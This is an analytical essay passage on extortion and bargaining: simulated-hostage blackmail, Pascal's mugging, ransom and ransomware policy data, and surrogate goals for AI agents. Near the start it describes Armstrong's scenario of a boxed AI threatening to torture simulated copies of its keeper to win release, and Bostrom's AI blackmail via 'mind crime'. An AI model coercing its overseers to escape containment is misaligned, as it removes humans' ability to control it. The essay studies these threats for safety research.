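If Alice wants victims she can hold in her own territory and create in any number, computer simulations may suit her. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI might run simulations detailed enough to be conscious, and blackmail outsiders who cared about them by threatening to mistreat the simulations. He called the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime."

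Bob can't easily tell whether the simulations could suffer. DiGiovanni notes that philosophers disagree about whether any digital mind could. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the simulations would be conscious and a 30 per cent chance that Alice will carry out her threat if he refuses. If he values preventing their suffering at 1,000, the expected harm from refusing is 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60. That is more than the 40 she demands, so doubt about consciousness may not be enough to make him refuse.

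Secrecy also weakens her position. If nobody can see inside her computers, she can save processing time by not carrying out the threat after Bob refuses, without hurting her reputation. Bob may therefore expect her to drop the threat unless she has bound herself to it. He could ask for proof that the hostages are real, but if targets respond only to proof, threateners have a reason to create conscious hostages instead of bluffing.

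In 2010, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, described a version of this threat that works even on a selfish target. An AI locked inside a secure computer tells its keeper that it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture them unless he lets it out. It adds that every copy will believe it is the keeper, having this same conversation. If there are a million copies, the keeper may conclude that he has only about a one in a million chance of being the original, and so fear the torture for his own sake.

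Still, the AI gains only if the original keeper opens the door, because the copies can't open it. If the AI can predict that he will refuse, running the copies uses computing power and gains it nothing. The keeper is then in much the same position as Bob when Bob decides whether to adopt a policy of refusing.

### Pascal's mugging

A threat can name stakes so large that the target's doubts hardly matter. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. He called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. In Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger promises a fantastic reward for the victim's wallet instead of making a threat.

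Suppose Bob minds each death as much as losing $1,000. If the stranger claims he will kill N people, and Bob gives the claim a probability p, he should pay when

p × N × 1,000 > 5.

With a trillion victims, p only has to be above five in a million billion. If Bob thinks the claim is less likely than that, the stranger can name a larger number. Yudkowsky's number takes a few symbols to write but has more digits than the observable universe could hold. Adding another symbol would make it vastly larger, and it is hard to see why that should make the story less likely by an equally large factor.

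This is the limiting case of ordinary bargaining under threat. As the threatened harm grows, Bob's critical risk, the probability above which he gives in, falls towards zero. It stops falling if there is a cap on how much any harm can count for him. If the cap is 100, he will never give up 40 unless the threat is more than 40 per cent likely to be carried out.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reply that doesn't require a ceiling. If one person decides the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position. Bob's probability that he is that person should therefore fall in proportion as N grows, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. One problem is that Bob would also have to dismiss very good evidence if that many lives really did depend on him.

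Bob has a good reason to refuse if his concern for others is limited, since anybody can easily make such a claim and being known to pay would attract more muggers. But if his concern has no limit, losing all his money to muggers is still trivial compared with the number of supposed victims. He then needs some reason to think that paying leads to more deaths, or that the threat is so unlikely to be real that the expected number of deaths is tiny despite the number of supposed victims.

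Large stakes alone don't make the argument about s-risks a Pascal's mugging. A mugger offers no evidence except his own word, and he chooses stakes large enough to outweigh his listener's doubt. With s-risks, people can look for evidence on whether AI systems could bind themselves or how often bargaining fails. It would closely resemble a mugging if those investigations left only a tiny probability and someone still defended the argument by pointing to the number of possible victims.

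### Hiding what one cares about

If people choose threats based on what they believe a target values, the target has a reason to hide or misrepresent his values. Baumann mentions this as a possible defence but doesn't develop it. Its main drawback is that people also need to know each other's values to trade. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie cares about recycling and her neighbour about litter, and each agrees to do what the other wants. Neither could have proposed the deal if both had hidden what they cared about.

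Suppose Bob could gain 30 from a deal by revealing that he cares about animals, but with probability t someone would use the information to extort 40 from him. He expects to gain from revealing it if 40t is below 30, which means t is below 75 per cent. If he would refuse the extortion and lose 100 when the threatener carried out the threat, the limit falls to 30 per cent.

He may not be able to keep his values secret anyway. His donations and votes give clues, and if he is an AI system, others may be able to read his code. Silence could also give him away if indifferent agents can prove their indifference, and an unproven denial is as unconvincing as an unproven claim that he never gives in to threats.

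These incentives favor agents that care about nobody else, because there are fewer ways to threaten them. An agent that does care about others has to give in to threats, refuse and risk the harm, or hide that it cares. Some researchers have looked for ways to redesign an agent's values so that it can keep its concern for others without exposing them to this risk.

The same difficulty arises when one agent acts for another. Baumann imagines an AI system that manages large financial resources and has learned to infer what people want. Another system that wants those resources could threaten to violate human preferences as effectively as possible, for instance by killing people. An AI aligned with someone, meaning that it pursues what she wants, can be threatened through whatever she values. If it isn't aligned with her, threats against its own goals needn't hurt her, but it also isn't pursuing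 what she wants.

Given that choice, most people would take alignment and accept the vulnerability. The choice may be less stark than it sounds, because a system could share its owner's values and still have a poor policy for dealing with threats, such as handing over everything to the first plausible extortionist. One could call that a failure of alignment too, since the owner would surely have wanted the system to consult her before giving away so much. But she can ask for such caution only if she has some idea of how she would want the system to respond to threats.

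## Refusing when someone else bears the harm

The simplest instruction an owner could give her system is never to concede. If Alice threatens the owner's property, the owner accepts a larger loss if deterrence fails, in return for fewer threats. If Alice instead threatens to hurt Dave, the owner still keeps her money by refusing, but Dave bears the loss if Alice carries out the threat.

### How much deterrence is enough

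Earlier, Bob did better to refuse if fewer than 40 per cent of possible threateners would threaten him whatever his policy was. Similarly, if threateners carry out every threat he refuses, refusing is better over time only if it cuts the number of threats to below 40/100 of what he would receive if people knew that he conceded. If Bob counts each harm as 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. The table shows his loss from refusing for every 100 threats he would have received if he were known to concede. Conceding to all 100 would lose him 4,000.

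| Threats that remain if Bob refuses | Loss if each harm counts as 100 | Loss if each harm counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 3,000 |

A policy that prevents 95 threats out of 100 is a great success in the middle column and a failure in the last one.

The test is easier to pass if threateners sometimes bluff. If they carry out only half of the threats Bob refuses, the limits double to 80 and 8 per cent. The test is also easier to pass if a concession does damage beyond the 40, for instance because Alice spends the money on her next attack.

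Suppose the 20 remaining threats in the table's 20-threat row are all threats to hurt strangers. A treasurer whose only job is to protect a fund would refuse to pay, because refusing saves 4,000 and the fund loses nothing when the threats are carried out. Someone who cares only about suffering could accept the same numbers and still disagree with this policy, because 20 people would be hurt who would otherwise have been safe. To her, the money matters only for the suffering it could prevent elsewhere. Refusing saves 200 for each person hurt, so she should refuse only if spending 200 on something else would prevent more suffering than carrying out one threat causes, or if the payments would themselves lead to enough harm.

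Refusing to pay can be better even for potential hostages if paying doesn't reliably save them. Suppose kidnappers would take 100 people from targets who pay and hurt 30 of them anyway, but would hurt only 20 people if targets refused. Anyone who might be taken hostage would then prefer, in advance, that targets refuse. Once taken, though, a hostage would want the target to pay.

### Kavka's paradoxes

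Kavka's paradoxes of nuclear deterrence also concern harm to people who had no part in the decision, since a nation that retaliated would kill innocent people to no purpose. The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The second is that a rational and morally good agent may be unable to form the intention to retaliate, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. The third is that it may then be right for her to try to corrupt herself so that she can form it.

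Refusal raises much the same problem as retaliation. Bob's sincere intention to let Dave suffer rather than give in may be what keeps Alice from threatening Dave. But if Bob cares about Dave more than about anything he could give Alice, they can both foresee that he will give in. Bob could make himself care less, as the householder in Parfit's story did with a drug, but he would then also care less about Dave when nobody was threatening him.

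Kavka's nation would kill the innocent people itself, whereas Bob would be letting Alice hurt Dave. Many people will find this difference important, though it won't matter to someone who counts only the suffering. Someone who thinks that doing harm is much worse than allowing it can refuse with a clearer conscience than she could retaliate.

### Why each payment affects other people

A concession also affects the next target. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites a 2009 estimate by Brandt and Sandler that each concession to kidnappers leads to two or three further abductions. The paper adds that a concession makes other targets' declarations of refusal less believable.

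With the usual numbers, Bob saves 60 by paying. If his payment leads to threats against two strangers, who each pay 40, they lose 80 together, not counting the threats that their own payments will bring. Refusal is a collective good, like not overfishing a lake, because each target does better by paying even though all of them would be better off if nobody paid.

If the harm instead counts as 1,000, Bob's payment saves 960. Because of his payment, the two strangers still lose only 80 in total if they pay, but they lose 2,000 if they refuse and the threateners go ahead. A mixture of payers and refusers may therefore be the worst arrangement for victims, because the payers keep threats profitable and the threateners harm the refusers' hostages.

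An agreement among targets would help if they kept to it. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) summarises a 1988 analysis by Lapan and Sandler of when a government's pledge not to negotiate with terrorists works. The pledge must be credible, everyone must have all the important information, and terrorists must gain only from successful negotiations. The government must also spend enough on security to prevent successful hostage-taking. The article describes all of these assumptions as doubtful. It suggests that making the pledge credible might require a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking it.

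### Governments that refuse to ransom hostages

The United States has refused concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, when members of Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the captors killed two Americans and a Belgian. In the RAND Corporation report *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) writes that Nixon's answer to one question about one crisis became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

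Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in a database of terrorist incidents, or about eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing) and 48 in the 2000s. He finds no clear pattern, but with so few cases, a fairly large effect could go undetected.

He gives three reasons why the policy might not deter kidnappers. They may not know about it. They may not believe it, especially since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and families and companies have always been free to pay. Or they may not care, because they want publicity, protection from bombing or a concession from some other government. Kidnappers who would kill a hostage anyway to attract recruits aren't making a threat by the cost test.

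Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. In Argentina, the government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas switched to kidnapping company executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its own officials, but partly by moving the danger to other people.

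The strongest statistical case for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries, using a model that detects changes in the rate of kidnappings. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013.

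| Hostages' nationality | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

No group always paid or never paid, and the last two groups overlap heavily. The comparison is therefore between conceding in about a tenth of cases and conceding in a little under a quarter. A complete switch between always paying and never paying might have a larger effect. Jenkins adds that in the later period, al-Qaeda's kidnappers often operated in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

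If paying raises the number of kidnappings by 87 per cent, refusing keeps it at 100/187, or 53 per cent, of what it would be with payment. If the rise is 64 per cent, the figure is 61 per cent. Neither is below the 40 per cent limit, let alone 4 per cent. But that limit assumed that kidnappers carry out every threat, so we also need to look at what happens to the hostages.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses public sources to track 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. About a fifth of the hostages were American. Captors murdered 90 hostages, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 per cent of those from EU countries other than Britain got free, compared with 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. Islamic State held 16 continental Europeans in Syria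 and released 14 of them. It murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

These figures allow a rough version of the test that counts only hostages. If 75 per cent of hostages don't get out under refusal and 19 per cent don't get out under payment, refusal loses fewer people only if it cuts the number taken to below 19/75, or about 25 per cent, of what it would be under payment. On Brandt and colleagues' estimates, refusal cuts the number to between 53 and 61 per cent, so by this count it loses more hostages than it saves.

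However, the comparison assumes that the policy explains the whole difference in the hostages' fates. Islamic State was at war with the United States and had other reasons to kill Americans. If half of the American hostages would have been lost even with a ransom, the limit rises to 50/75, or 67 per cent, and refusal passes. Nobody has measured how much of the difference is due to hostility. France offers a comparison within one country, since 12 of its 16 hostage deaths came after it moved towards refusing in 2010. But France also attempted more rescues from then on, and some of the hostages died in those attempts or in reprisals for them.

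New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The United States had 225, Italy 148, France 143 and Britain 137. These totals are weak evidence about deterrence unless we also know how many people from each country were living or working near kidnappers. Loertscher and Milton's 2015 West Point study, which Jenkins reviews, also concluded that nationality affects what happens to hostages but not who is taken, because kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach. If so, refusing to pay would make captivity more dangerous for hostages without making kidnapping less likely.

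Ransoms can fund violence against people who never appear in a hostage database. Jenkins suggests thinking of a payment as the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy. The harm varies a lot between groups. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* puts ransoms at no more than about 4 per cent of Islamic State's income in 2014, while Jenkins describes them as a principal source of money for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen. A dollar paid to an affiliate with few other sources of money probably led to more violence than a dollar paid to Islamic State.

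### Italy's freeze on families' assets

Italy tried to take the decision whether to pay a ransom away from families. A law of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and close relatives, which magistrates could previously do at their discretion. In theory, this solves both the commitment problem and the collective one, because relatives who can't reach their money can't pay, even if they want to.

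Kidnapping did largely disappear in Italy, but the decline began well before the freeze became law. Barbieri and Mete (2021) show this in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia's role. They count 511 kidnappings nationwide from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 in the following ten years. Meanwhile, the drug trade had become more attractive, prison terms had become harsher, and the police had become better at tracing kidnappers. At Luino, armed officers killed an entire gang before it could carry out a planned abduction. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the freeze was "not a watershed moment", and they think it highly likely that people kept paying ransoms after it.

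One of their cases also shows that a concession may not end the harm. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988, and his family paid them a billion lire that August. The kidnappers called it a first instalment and kept him. He escaped in January 1990, after 743 days.

Detotto and colleagues tested whether the freeze changed how long victims were held, using 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. In their main model, it made no significant difference. When they allowed for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, captivity was shorter after the law. They suggest that the law split kidnappings into very short ones, which families settled before the authorities could act, and very long ones, in which raising money secretly took months. This explanation is plausible, but only about 17 of their cases came after the law.

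They also left out the 28 kidnappings in which the victim died, so their results can't show whether the freeze saved lives. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon write in their encyclopedia entry, *Ransom Kidnapping*, that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may increase deaths and lengthen captivity. The effect on deaths is hard to isolate because sentencing also changed. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that more hostages died after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, which reduced the additional punishment for murder. The trend reversed when Italy later increased the penalty for killing a hostage.

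### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money for restoring it or keeping it private. The direct target is often a company or public body, but the harm can fall on patients whose operations a hospital has to cancel, or on people whose records end up online.

Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis showing that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record. Total payments fell for the second year running, to about $820 million. Attacks have continued, as one would expect if they take little effort. In the earlier example, a threatener who demanded 40 and would lose 1 by carrying out the threat needed only one target in 41 to pay. Breaking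 into a network takes more work than making that threat, but a gang can still profit when seven victims out of ten refuse.

North Carolina banned ransom payments by state agencies and local governments in a 2021 budget law, and Florida passed a similar ban in 2022. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced plans for a wider ban in Britain, which would cover the whole public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs.

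The British ban is not yet law. The government consulted on it from January 2025 and confirmed in July 2025 that it would go ahead. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* then noted that the ban was missing from the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, and suggested that it had lost momentum. The Cabinet Office now says the ban will be in the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain how the government would enforce the ban. Private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay, though Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that medium and large ones would have to tell the government.

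Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72 per cent of respondents to the consultation supported the ban and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covers. Some participants in a 2025 workshop described by Help Net Security were more doubtful. They said most attackers are opportunists who don't single out Britain, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total. A gang that sends the same malicious email to thousands of addresses may not find out that one of them belongs to a hospital until it is inside the network. The ban will then prevent the hospital from paying, and its patients will bear the harm even though the gang never took the ban into account.

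Gangs that do take the ban into account could target private firms instead, as Argentina's guerrillas did. That would help the hospitals and might reduce total suffering, since customers can find another shop more easily than patients can find another operating theatre. But an evaluation that counted only attacks on hospitals would overstate the ban's benefits. The figures will also be hard to compare over time, because the new reporting rules would reveal attacks that victims now keep quiet.

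### Single encounters with very high stakes

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs threaten many victims, and can learn from each one how the next is likely to respond. Much of the case for refusing them is that it protects those future victims. If Alice will only ever threaten one target, once, the target's refusal protects nobody later. It can help only if Alice predicts it and decides not to make the threat.

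That prediction might work better than it has between people. Two of Jenkins's three explanations for why the American policy may not deter kidnappers are that they don't know about it and that they don't believe it. An agent that could let others inspect how it makes decisions might remove both problems, and no relatives or employers would make exceptions to its policy. The hostage studies may therefore underestimate how well a fully visible refusal could deter threats. His third explanation, that the kidnappers want something other than the concession, would still apply.

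High stakes make the test much harder to pass. If the harm counts as 1,000, refusing has to prevent more than 96 per cent of threats, and if it counts as 100,000, more than 99.96 per cent. The human studies disagree about whether refusing reduces kidnappings at all, and the most favourable estimate is that it prevents a little under half of them. A record of a few hundred kidnappings could not show that a policy meets such high thresholds. Unlike a target in a single encounter, a government can also change a mistaken policy after the first few deaths.

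Jenkins found that kidnapping depended most on whether the authorities caught the kidnappers and broke up their groups. Kidnapping stayed rare in the United States, even though Americans routinely paid ransoms there, because kidnappers were likely to go to prison. If nobody is strong enough to punish the threatener, a target that refuses lacks the safeguard that seems to have protected hostages best.

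## Surrogate goals and other ways to change what can be threatened

If Bob refuses a threat against Dave and Alice carries it out, Dave suffers. If Bob always pays, he loses money and attracts more threats. Some researchers have proposed that Bob try to give Alice a reason to threaten something harmless instead, so that nobody has to suffer when bargaining breaks down.

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adds and protects as strongly as its real goal, so that threateners target the added one, which is harmless to violate. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 essay.

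### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Bob wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Alice can threaten to kill him unless he pays. Bob then changes his values so that he also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. His utility function changes from U to U + V, where V assigns a very low value to any outcome with such a sphere. Alice can now threaten to make the sphere, and if she carries out that threat, Bob is horrified but stays alive.

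The same change would protect Dave. Suppose Bob comes to dislike the sphere being made exactly as much as he dislikes Dave being hurt, and Alice would lose the same 10 by making it.

| What happens | Alice | Bob, by his original goals | Bob, by his new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob concedes | +40 | −40 | −40 |
| Bob refuses and Alice hurts Dave | −10 | −100 | −100 |
| Bob refuses and Alice makes the sphere | −10 | 0 | −100 |

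Bob may still concede, because under his new goals a sphere is as bad as an injury to Dave. Suppose Alice threatens him 100 times, he pays 60 times, and she carries out the other 40 threats. Without the surrogate goal, he loses 2,400 in payments and 4,000 in harm. With it, he still pays the 2,400, which Alice may use to become more dangerous, but the 4,000 in harm does not occur. Baumann accepts that extortion itself needs another remedy and suggests combining surrogate goals with other measures that work.

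Surrogate goals also deflect only what the cost test counts as a threat. A polluter who saves 10 by dumping waste in Bob's stream wants to get rid of the waste, and making a sphere instead wouldn't do that.

People can't easily decide to dread an arbitrary object such as a sphere. Baumann wonders whether anger at flag burning works a little like a surrogate goal, with the flag standing in for the country, but he calls the comparison debatable. Designers have more freedom to choose what an AI system tries to avoid. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on language models. In its example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to mind just as much if the rival burns $100 instead. The rival can then apply the same pressure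 by threatening to burn the money, which wouldn't hurt the business.

### What the new goal has to be like

A surrogate goal should make no difference when nobody is threatening Bob. An AI system that feared toy guns as much as real ones might waste its owner's money campaigning to ban toy guns. To avoid this kind of problem, Baumann chose an object that practically never occurs by chance, and he suggests specifying a temperature or an irregular shape to make it even rarer. Alternatively, Bob could object to spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat. Bob would then need a reliable way to distinguish threats from trade, and every baseline for doing that gives awkward results in some cases.

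The surrogate goal should also be separate from the real one. If Bob's new goal were to prevent murder, Alice could violate both goals at once by killing him. Even with a separate goal, she might threaten both to kill him and to make a sphere, to put as much pressure on him as possible. Baumann proposes making Bob's horror grow with the size of the sphere, so that Alice can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

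Alice also has to believe that Bob has changed. If she thinks he is pretending, she will threaten his life as before. Bob is then no worse off than if he had never changed, because he still cares about his life and responds to the threat as he would have before. Convincing her is difficult, partly because once Bob dreads spheres, he has an incentive to hide it. Baumann therefore suggests that he announce the change before making it.

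*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that people usually infer what someone values from what he does. Bob looks both ways before crossing the road, which is evidence that he wants to live. If his surrogate goal never affects his ordinary behaviour, others have no such evidence of it. He could spend money on preventing spheres to prove he has the goal, but that is the interference he wanted to avoid. Opponents may also not study him individually. In a fist fight, a man aims for the face because people generally dislike being hit there, and he will ignore an opponent who claims to find a light tap on the chest much worse. A surrogate goal might therefore work only if a large part of the population adopted it. AI systems whose goals others could inspect would avoid much of this difficulty, particularly if their designers built in the surrogate goal from the start.

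### Keeping threats as attractive as before

Baumann's last requirement, threatener-neutrality, is that the change should leave Alice's prospects roughly the same. When Alice and Bob haggled under Nash's rule, the payment was half the difference between Bob's loss and hers if she carried out the threat, so she got 45. If she would lose 30 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat against the sphere, she would get only 35 by making it, so she would keep threatening Dave. If she would lose nothing, she would get 50 and threaten the sphere instead, but Bob would pay more, and other people would have more reason to threaten him too.

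Bob might adopt a policy of never conceding to make threats less attractive. But if Alice sees him about to do something that will lower her income, she has a reason to threaten punishment for it. Bob doesn't yet care about spheres, so only a punishment aimed at his real goal could stop him. A measure he took to protect Dave could therefore get Dave hurt. Alice has no such reason if the measure leaves her no worse off. Baumann doesn't think this argument is decisive, and he allows that measures hostile to threateners may still be worth taking. He suggests that Bob adopt the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later measures falls on spheres.

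If the two threats are exactly equal, though, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob can make the sphere threat slightly easier for her to carry out than the real one, or he can commit to conceding slightly less often when she threatens Dave. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if Bob concedes less often, a threatener who has overlooked the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, will threaten Dave anyway and meet more resistance than before.

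Circumstances also change. New mining technology could make platinum cheap, or industry could use up the supply. Baumann suggests a rule for choosing a different surrogate goal in each situation, always one about as easy to threaten as the real goal. He admits that such a rule is hard to specify.

### What happens when Alice and Bob are unsure

If both sides knew about small mismatches, Bob could correct them with a tiny discount. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows why that may be too little if Alice isn't sure how strongly Bob would react to a threat involving the sphere. Let x be how vulnerable a goal is to threats, and suppose she knows that x is 1 for his real goal. If her payoff rises in proportion to x, she will switch to the sphere as long as its average x is above 1. But her payoff might instead be 1 − 1/x, which is very low when Bob hardly cares and rises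 little once he cares a lot. Threatening the real goal is then worth 0 to her. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that x is only 1/2 for the sphere, which would give her −1. Her average payoff from the sphere is then below 0 however high x is in the other case, so she won't switch. Baumann doesn't claim that real threateners have payoffs like this.

The other difficulty is that Alice may know things that Bob doesn't, such as how much trouble each threat would cause her with the police or with third parties. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, assumes that she threatens whichever goal would be cheaper for her to violate. Bob's gain from having the surrogate goal is then

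p × T × (the chance that she chooses the sphere),

where T is his loss when she carries out a threat against the real goal and p is the probability that she carries one out. Against this, a cheaper threat improves her bargaining position. Under Nash's rule, Bob's payment rises on average by

α/2 × (the average amount she saves by choosing the sphere),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how credible her threats are, and the saving counts as zero whenever she sticks to the real goal.

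Suppose T is 100, p is 10 per cent and α is 1/2. Alice's loss from carrying out each threat is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and only she knows the actual losses. Bob can choose a sphere for which her average loss is the same as for the real threat, or 10 or 20 lower.

| Average discount for Alice | Threats that move to the sphere | Harm Bob avoids | Extra he pays | Net gain |
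|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 76% | 7.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 92% | 9.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

With no discount, half of the threats still target the real goal, and Bob pays a little more anyway because Alice can pick whichever threat suits her. A discount of 20 moves nearly all the threats to the surrogate goal but concedes too much to Alice. If Alice carried out only 2 per cent of her threats, each of the three spheres would lose Bob more than it saved him. If Dave's suffering counted as 1,000, the harm avoided would be ten times as large and the extra payment would stay the same, so the largest discount would be the best of the three. Surrogate goals therefore look most worthwhile for agents with a lot to lose, including those who care strongly about suffering.

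### Other people's goals, and other effects of a threat

Surrogate goals are harder to match to the original threats when several people can be threatened at once. Suppose Bob and Carol both care about Dave, and each would pay 40 to protect him. Alice can then collect 80 with one threat against Dave. If Bob's surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres and Carol's is to prevent gold cubes, a threat against either goal brings in only 40, so Alice goes on threatening Dave. If both have the goal of preventing spheres, a threat to make one puts pressure on them both, as a threat against Dave would. But Bob also cares about his son, whom Carol has never met. When Alice would once have threatened the son, she now threatens to make a sphere, and this puts pressure on Carol too, which a threat against the son would not have done.

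Baumann suggests that everyone use the same system for matching goals, so that people with similar real goals get similar surrogate goals. Since any particular choice is arbitrary, they might struggle to all settle on one without talking to each other. Some might also cheat, for instance by choosing an unusual surrogate goal, hoping to attract fewer threats.

A threat can also have effects that a threat involving a sphere can't reproduce. For example, a punch in the face hurts, but it may also knock a man out so that he can't hit back. Bob could answer his rival's hostile adverts with his own campaign, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is no obvious equivalent when the rival is burning money. They also mention threats that involve a third party. In all these cases, somebody has to decide what responding "in the same way" would mean.

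### Would Bob keep the goal?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar idea and argued that it would fail. In his version, an AI's values include the belief that the worst possible event is for someone to write a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. Extortionists would then threaten to write it. But an intelligent system would realise that people would write the string only because the system minds. By its own values, the best way to prevent this would be to build a successor that doesn't mind, so it would delete the goal. Baumann suggests that the system might instead protect the string with another surrogate goal.

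Yudkowsky's first fix is to choose an event that nobody otherwise cares about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe if the system did nothing. The system would then need successors that cared enough to prevent the event. Preventing it would take them a little effort, so Bob's first requirement would no longer be fully met.

Baumann would instead have Bob commit to keeping his new values, perhaps by caring about the values themselves. He concedes that a complete ban on changing them could be unwise if a good reason to change turned up later. He also points out that an updateless agent doesn't need to change its values. It will respond to sphere threats as if they mattered if that is the best policy in advance. DiGiovanni likewise says in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the target need only be as likely to concede to the harmless threat as to an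 equally credible real one.

That version avoids Yudkowsky's objection but has an older problem. If Bob privately doesn't mind spheres, then when Alice threatens to make one, he would do better to refuse than to follow his policy and pay 40 to prevent something harmless. Alice will threaten the sphere only if she believes he will stick to that policy, so he has to be able to commit as firmly as an agent that never pays.

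### When a failed threat no longer hurts

In 2021, the researcher Vojta Kovařík objected that surrogate goals rely on people bargaining as they did before, even though everyone now knows that failure does less damage. He illustrates this with a merchant who sends caravans through a forest full of bandits. The caravans promise to treat toy guns exactly like real ones. If a caravan resists bandits with toy guns, its guards fall over and pretend to be dead until the robbery is settled, and nobody gets hurt. The table gives the merchant's payoffs.

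| | Bandits use real guns | Bandits use toy guns |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3 | 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2 | 9 |

The merchant does better to give in while the guns are real, and to resist once more than half of the bandits have switched to toy guns. He can resist without breaking his promise by ordering his caravans to resist both kinds of bandits. Resistance may also spread without his deciding on it, since if some caravans happen to resist more, they will earn more and other merchants will copy them. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns, and if the merchant has already given the order to resist, people will get shot.

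The bandits could also give up and become farmers, which seems like a good outcome. In Kovařík's variant, the same change leaves both sides worse off because the bandits are replaced with rangers, who keep the forest free of monsters and live on what the caravans pay. Each side originally got 3. If the caravans stop paying and the rangers leave to farm, the rangers get 1 and the merchant gets −1.

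One reply is that the merchant should go further and commit to giving in as often as would have been best if toy guns had never existed, and that the bandits should accept nothing less. Kovařík agreed that this commitment would work, but said he had no clear idea how anyone could make it. It depends on what the merchant would have done in a world where nobody had thought of toy guns, and that world might differ from ours in many other ways. He thought such a commitment was more realistic for very advanced AI systems.

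Timing may also help. DiGiovanni reasons that if an agent adopts the surrogate goal before choosing its bargaining policy, it will already mind the harmless threats when it chooses, so it will have no reason to become more stubborn. If the agent settles the policy first, or its owner keeps adjusting it afterwards, whoever makes those choices knows that spheres are harmless and may be tempted to take more risks. Delegating one isolated negotiation to a system with a surrogate goal should therefore be safer than retraining the system every year based on its results.

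Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Kovařík objects that the parties might not keep those strategies once they know about the change.

### Making the violation a good thing

Bob could go further and choose a surrogate goal whose violation he would originally have welcomed. If he came to dread a cure for a disease, for example, Alice would have to produce the cure to carry out her threat. Baumann calls this variant brittle. Bob would have to dread the cure only if it resulted from a threat, because otherwise he would obstruct medical research.

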